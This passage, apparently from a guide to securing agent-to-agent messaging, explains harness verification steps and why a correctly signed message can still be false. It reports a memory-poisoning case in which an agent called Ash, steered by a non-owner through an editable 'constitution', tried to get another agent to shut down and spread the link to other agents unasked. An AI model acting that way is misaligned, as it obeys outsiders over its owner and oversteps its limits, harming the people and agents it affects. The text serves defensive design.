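7. It removes any text that resembles a conversation marker and gives the model the reply as a tool result, labelled "purchasing agent, verified".
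8. The harness compares the reply with the order in the accounts. The payment still needs the owner's approval, because it is over €2,000.

A stranger who copies the purchasing agent's name fails at step 4, and a recording of last month's answer fails at step 5. A stolen token fails at step 6 if the thief can't also sign as the purchasing agent.

The message can pass every step and still be false. Suppose a thief emailed the purchasing department a fake order confirmation, and the purchasing agent saved it as a real order. The agent's reply to the invoice agent is then honest and correctly signed, but wrong. The signature proves only that the message came from the purchasing agent's harness, not that the agent had the authority to say what it said or that nobody had misled it.

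This happened to an agent called Ash. A researcher who wasn't its owner persuaded it to write a "constitution" for the chat server and save a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" with special rules. On one of these holidays, Ash tried to make another agent shut down by emailing it. Ash also shared the link with other agents without being asked. A signature on these messages would have been valid, because Ash did send them, and the word "verified" might have made the other agents more willing to comply.

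The label at step 7 should therefore identify only the sender of the reply to the model. The comparison at step 8 provides independent evidence if an employee entered the order in the accounts. If the purchasing agent entered it from the same fake email, the two records will match, and the owner will need to ask whoever supposedly ordered the paper.
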